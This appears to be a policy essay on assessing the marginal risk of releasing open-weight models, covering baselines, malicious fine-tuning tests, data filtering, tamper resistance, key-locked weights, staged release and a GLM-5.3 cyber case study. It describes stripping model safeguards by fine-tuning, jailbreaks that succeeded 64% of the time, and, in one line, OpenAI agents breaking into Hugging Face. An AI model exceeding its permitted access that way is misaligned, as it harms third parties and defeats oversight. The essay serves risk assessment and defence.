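Models have become much more capable since 2024, when it made sense to compare a model's advice with a web search or a textbook. A search engine can't build an exploit, so for hacking, a model now has to be compared with other models. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, reports that models have passed doctoral-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents. An incident that involved a model could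 have happened without it, so the question Kapoor and colleagues asked still needs an answer each time. But the NTIA's conclusion was about the models of 2024 and can't settle whether to release one in 2026.

### The baseline problem

The second term in the formula, the harm without the release, is called the baseline. If developers always compare a new model with the last one published, many small increases in harm can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds less than 5 units of harm a year. Twelve releases that add 4 units each would all pass, but together they would add 48.

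Developers can also argue that a release is responsible only for the harm it adds before a rival releases an equally capable model. If the rival will do so in three months, and the ability does 10 units of harm a month, releasing now adds 30 units. This reasoning is correct for one lab, but in a close race every lab can use it, so each takes responsibility for only a few months of harm and the rest is left unassigned. A release can also change what rivals do, because they can study the model, build on it and distil from it. Some of the harm that the developer assumes rivals would cause anyway may therefore depend on its own decision.

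To track how risk builds up across releases, an assessor could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on 1 January 2026, and set a limit on the total increase. However, this method attributes to the newest model harm that older ones would have caused anyway. It therefore makes sense to use the marginal measure to decide whether a particular release makes things worse, and the cumulative measure to decide whether the rules for releases are too loose.

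No single lab has much reason to track the cumulative increase in capability from successive releases, so governments should do it. They already have some of the data. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and said the same of GLM-5.3 in September. Adding up such increases would be straightforward if testers kept using the same tasks, although any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy.

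### Testing the worst case

Testing a model as its developer ships it can badly understate what people will do with it. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In worst-case testing, the developer retrains its own model to try to make it as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish it.

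An attacker who has the weights can remove the model's refusals and also train it in subjects it may be bad at, such as biology. A test of the risk therefore has to measure the abilities a determined person could add as well as those already in the weights.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

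OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, and with open-weight models including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The retrained model did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both domains. At most, it added slightly to the biological ability already available from open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, those models came close to it without any retraining. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

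The comparison with o3 is more reassuring because it relates gpt-oss to a fixed level of danger. The comparison with other open-weight models has the baseline problem, since gpt-oss would have passed just as easily if DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published something dangerous. Both comparisons also rely on test scores, which don't show how far a beginner would get in a laboratory. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it had outside experts review the method.

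A more basic difficulty is that the worst case gets worse after release. OpenAI could test gpt-oss only with the training methods, data and tools of mid-2025, but anyone with a copy can use later ones, or distil a newer, stronger model into it. A developer could allow for this by including distillation from the best available teacher in its tests, and by leaving a margin below its danger threshold for future teachers. It would have to guess how large that margin should be, but could base the guess partly on how quickly fine-tuning has improved older open-weight models.

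### A worked decision

Because nobody can recall published weights, the timing of a release matters more than it does for a closed model. Suppose testing a model for a month forgoes 10 units of benefit, the tests catch 80% of dangerous models, and publishing a dangerous one does 1,000 units of harm. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it now has an expected loss of $1000p$. Testing first has an expected loss of $10 + 0.2 \times 1000p$, because the tests miss a fifth of dangerous models.

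| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost of releasing now | Cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 14 |
| 1.25% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 12 |

Testing is worth the delay if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1.25%. In general, the threshold is the loss from the delay divided by the product of two numbers: the chance that testing would catch a dangerous model and the harm that releasing one would cause.

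The result is very different for a closed model. Suppose the 1,000 units of harm would build up at 50 a month over 20 months. A closed provider that noticed the problem after one month could withdraw the model and limit the harm to 50. At a 2% chance of danger, the expected loss would then be 1 unit from releasing now and 10.2 from testing first. The provider could reasonably release the model and watch what happened, but a developer releasing open weights has to find out beforehand whether the model is dangerous.

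The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the tests wrongly flagged 5% of safe models as dangerous, and abandoning a safe model lost 100 units of benefit, the expected loss from testing first would rise from 14 to 18.9 at a 2% chance of danger. That is still slightly less than the 20 expected without testing, but testing wouldn't be worthwhile if the false-alarm rate were somewhat higher. The calculation also leaves out any benefits lost when a developer correctly withholds a dangerous model.

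It also counts all 1,000 of the harm, when it should count only the harm the release adds. If a rival's forthcoming model would cause half the damage anyway, the figure falls to 500. At a 2% chance of danger, releasing now then has the lower expected loss, 10 against 12 for testing first. The rival can do the same calculation and reach the same answer, so two labs that would each have tested their models if they were alone may both skip the tests.

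Finally, the developer loses customers and attention during the month of testing, whereas most of the 1,000 units of harm would fall on hospitals, businesses and others who had no part in the decision. A developer that counted only a hundredth of that harm as its own would never test, because it would lose 10 units by testing and save at most 8. Nobody knows the real probabilities or losses. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes a developer write down its estimates, so that others can see which ones the decision depends on.

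### What distillation adds to the assessment

An assessor looking at a distilled model should start with its teacher and training data, which show what abilities the developer was trying to add and therefore where to test hardest. If the data included thousands of reasoning traces about software flaws, for example, the assessor should test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in a browser, because a general programming score is a poor measure of that ability.

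Such information is often missing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did not disclose the model's training data. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The suspicion fits what Anthropic and the American agencies say about Z.ai. Graphistry also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the American models, but this is weak evidence of distillation because a lab can reach a similar score in other ways.

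Whether Graphistry is right makes no difference to what an attacker can do with the weights, but it does affect the baseline. A single release changes less if the ability came mostly from distilling a widely available teacher, because other labs can probably add it to their models soon. The release adds more harm if the teacher's provider has since shut distillers out, because rivals may then need much longer. Publishing the student's weights also gives everyone another model to distill from.

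The assessor should also check whether the student and teacher share a base model, because hidden traits pass more easily between models that do. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, according to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, so any unwanted behavior found in one is worth looking for in the other, whether or not one taught the other.

Third, an assessor needs to know what rules the developer used to filter the pre-training data and the teacher's answers. Removing virology papers from the pre-training data achieves little if the developer then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's detailed answers about virology. Discarding every refusal from the teacher's answers can remove the examples of restraint while leaving the answers that teach dangerous skills.

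Hardware affects how many people can run the student privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights (the 320 billion sometimes given is for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published separately). At 8 bits per weight, the full model takes up 753 gigabytes and needs at least ten data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes, which works out at about 2.3 bits per weight. That would just fit on three such processors, which would cost $6 an hour at $2 each. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate. Far more people could run a distilled model that fits on a single graphics card, and anyone can make one from a large open-weight model. The developer should therefore also test a small student of its own model.

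After a model's weights are released, other people quickly publish modified versions. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones, and shows 410,074 downloads in a month. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original model is a poor guide to the safety of such derivatives. They are right about refusal rates, which can be changed by fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. A careful worst-case test is more useful because it estimates in advance how dangerous the derivatives could become.

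### Filtering the training data

Some precautions may keep working after someone downloads the weights. The most promising is filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data, which Bengio and colleagues call the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge to undo it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not reduce their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents.

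Filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that one version of it was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that success seems to depend on the details of the filtering. Filtering works best when it removes most of a scientific field, and is much less effective against narrow topics. It also doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic or complying with harmful requests, because these depend more on behaviour than on knowledge.

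Hacking is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. A developer that removed everything about software flaws from the training data would get a model that wrote insecure code and couldn't repair it. A model can also gain the skill after pre-training, as GLM-5.3 did. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, which included practice at finding software flaws. Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew even faster. Filtering the pre-training documents would not have prevented this. Z.ai would have had to leave out some of the practice tasks, which would have weakened the defensive skill it wanted.

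### Making a model resist retraining

Researchers have also tried to train models so that harmful fine-tuning fails, or to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues doubt that any method could, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think the realistic aim is to make undoing them expensive.

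Retraining a model to remove its refusals would have to become very expensive to deter misuse. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $1,200. If a better method of protection raised the price to $100,000, most individuals would give up, but a ransomware gang willing to pay could still do it. Resistance to retraining therefore delays misuse after a release and shouldn't count as a permanent barrier. A developer can estimate the delay by paying several independent teams to break the protection and publishing what it cost them.

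### Locking abilities inside public weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting public and private abilities in the same file. Earlier researchers had trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, but an attacker could recover these abilities with a few demonstrations. The new method instead uses a secret key to rearrange the weights. The key lists pairs of components in different layers, making up about 5% of the model's weights, and applying it swaps the components in each pair. The model works as an ordinary language model without the key and becomes more capable when the key is applied.

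Rearranging a finished model would wreck it, so the two arrangements have to learn together from the start. During pre-training, the movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learn from both. The public arrangement thus comes to rely less on the weights that will later change. The researchers then freeze the 95% and train the movable weights on the private data. The loss is

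$$L = L_{\text{private}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{private}}$ measures how badly the keyed model predicts the private data, and the second term grows as the public model's probabilities on ordinary text move away from what they were before. The number $\beta$ sets how strictly training protects the public model.

El Feghali and colleagues tested this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. When they trained a model with 650 million weights on Spanish, the keyed version steadily improved at predicting Spanish text and the public version did not. In another test, the keyed version of a smaller model learned all 400 invented biographies, while the public version recalled none. The method can require as little as 5% extra pre-training. They also report that the lock resists fine-tuning and attackers who have part of the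 key.

These results are encouraging but far from a usable safeguard. The models had 180 million and 650 million weights, and GLM-5.3 is more than a thousand times as large. Spanish and invented biographies are also easier to separate from everything else than hacking is from programming. A developer couldn't add the lock to an existing model, and an attacker might teach the public version a missing skill from other data without touching the lock.

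The key that unlocks the restricted abilities could also leak. If a developer gave it to 100 trusted organisations, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The developer couldn't then change the lock on copies people had already downloaded. Keeping the restricted abilities on a server would be safer wherever the user can accept a hosted model.

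### Staged release and tiered rules

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected testers, then through an API, and finally as weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still has control. But testers who can only send prompts won't find out how the model behaves after retraining, so some of them need the weights, or at least a way to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines.

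Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer makes each stage depend on what it learned in the previous one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on demonstrated safety instead of a company's beliefs or commercial interests. They point out that there was no common standard for deciding which advanced models to publish, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Developers also cannot count on licence terms to prevent misuse. For example, Chinese military users allegedly ignored the terms of Meta's open-weight models.

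Toh and Jain propose a more detailed scheme with three tiers of access. Models for learning could have open weights, models for research might require registration, and the most powerful models would be available only to vetted organisations, without public weights. An independent body would judge each model's capability, autonomy, intended use and safety record, and the consequences of failure in the fields where people use it. It would then place the model in the highest tier that any one of these factors indicates. A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore be placed in the top tier.

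The advantage of this approach is that it assesses each model on what it can do instead of treating openness as good or bad in itself. But the tiers would need fixed thresholds. Toh and Jain describe the top tier as "at or near the frontier", which shifts as models improve. If an agency defined the tier that way, a model that could break into hospital computer systems would drop to a lower tier once better models appeared, even though the hospitals would be no safer. National rules also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, whose published models people anywhere can download.

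### GLM-5.3 as a test case

Cornelißen reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, under a more restrictive licence than GLM-5.2's. Between those dates, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai designed its safeguards to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing.

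How much GLM-5.3 added depends on the skill and the baseline. The table shows Z.ai's own figures. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, while the other two tests measure how well it exploits them. The last column shows how many of ExploitGym's 869 tasks each model completed within six hours.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
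| Kimi K3 (open, July) | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open, August) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

Kimi K3 was already public, so releasing GLM-5.3 added little to people's ability to find flaws but a good deal to their ability to exploit them. GLM-5.3 completed 60 more ExploitGym tasks than Kimi K3 and 91 more than GLM-5.2, which came out about ten weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol was still far better at exploiting flaws, but people could use it only through OpenAI's filters.

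On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI sells a closed competitor, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month before, but the warning was still a reasonable forecast of attackers' abilities, given the scores. It wasn't an estimate of marginal risk, because it left out how much of the acceleration would have happened anyway. That baseline should include attacks like the one the security company Dream reported in the week of GLM-5.3's launch, in which attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

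Anthropic's report of 29 September supplied part of what was missing. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber abilities available to malicious users, but accepted that defenders could benefit too. They found that simple techniques got past the safeguards at least 64% of the time, which suggests that Z.ai's two weeks of hardening achieved little. They did not try to measure how many more attacks would follow, or how many the model would help prevent.

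*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), written before GLM-5.3, argues that new tools help defenders more than attackers. Its reasons are that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more processors and can check their software before releasing it, while skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation. This has some support from Z.ai, which says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But finding a flaw protects only the organisations that install the fix. Saxe also says that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them by removing the safety training and adding attack skills.

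Nathan Lambert replied most directly to the warnings, writing more than a month after the release that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" and that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repair.

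He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. This matches what Anthropic's researcher had achieved with a popular browser, so the evidence no longer comes only from a competitor. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up such a site and bring people to it, and that an exploit is only one step towards doing harm. However, developing the exploit used to be one of the steps that required the rarest skills.

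Investigators can't tell how much harm GLM-5.3 caused from either the quiet month or Black October, because victims may take months to discover a break-in, and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. They could learn more from flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but GLM-5.2 can't, by measuring the time between a fix becoming public and the first attacks. If that interval shortened for flaws disclosed after 28 August, but not for flaws GLM-5.3 can't exploit, the release would be a likely cause. Other models released at about the same time would complicate the comparison.

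Z.ai's delay can be judged by what the company knew in August. At the rate in the worked example, waiting two weeks loses 5 units, so at a 2% chance of danger the tests would be worthwhile if they caught more than a quarter of dangerous models. But tests help only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result, and Z.ai had announced its release date before the testing was finished. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over the weights after release. Since the model was far better at building exploits than the company had expected, Z.ai would have done better to set conditions for release instead of a date. It could have waited until outside teams had retrained the model for attacks and reported the results, and until fixes for the worst flaws its partners found had reached most users.
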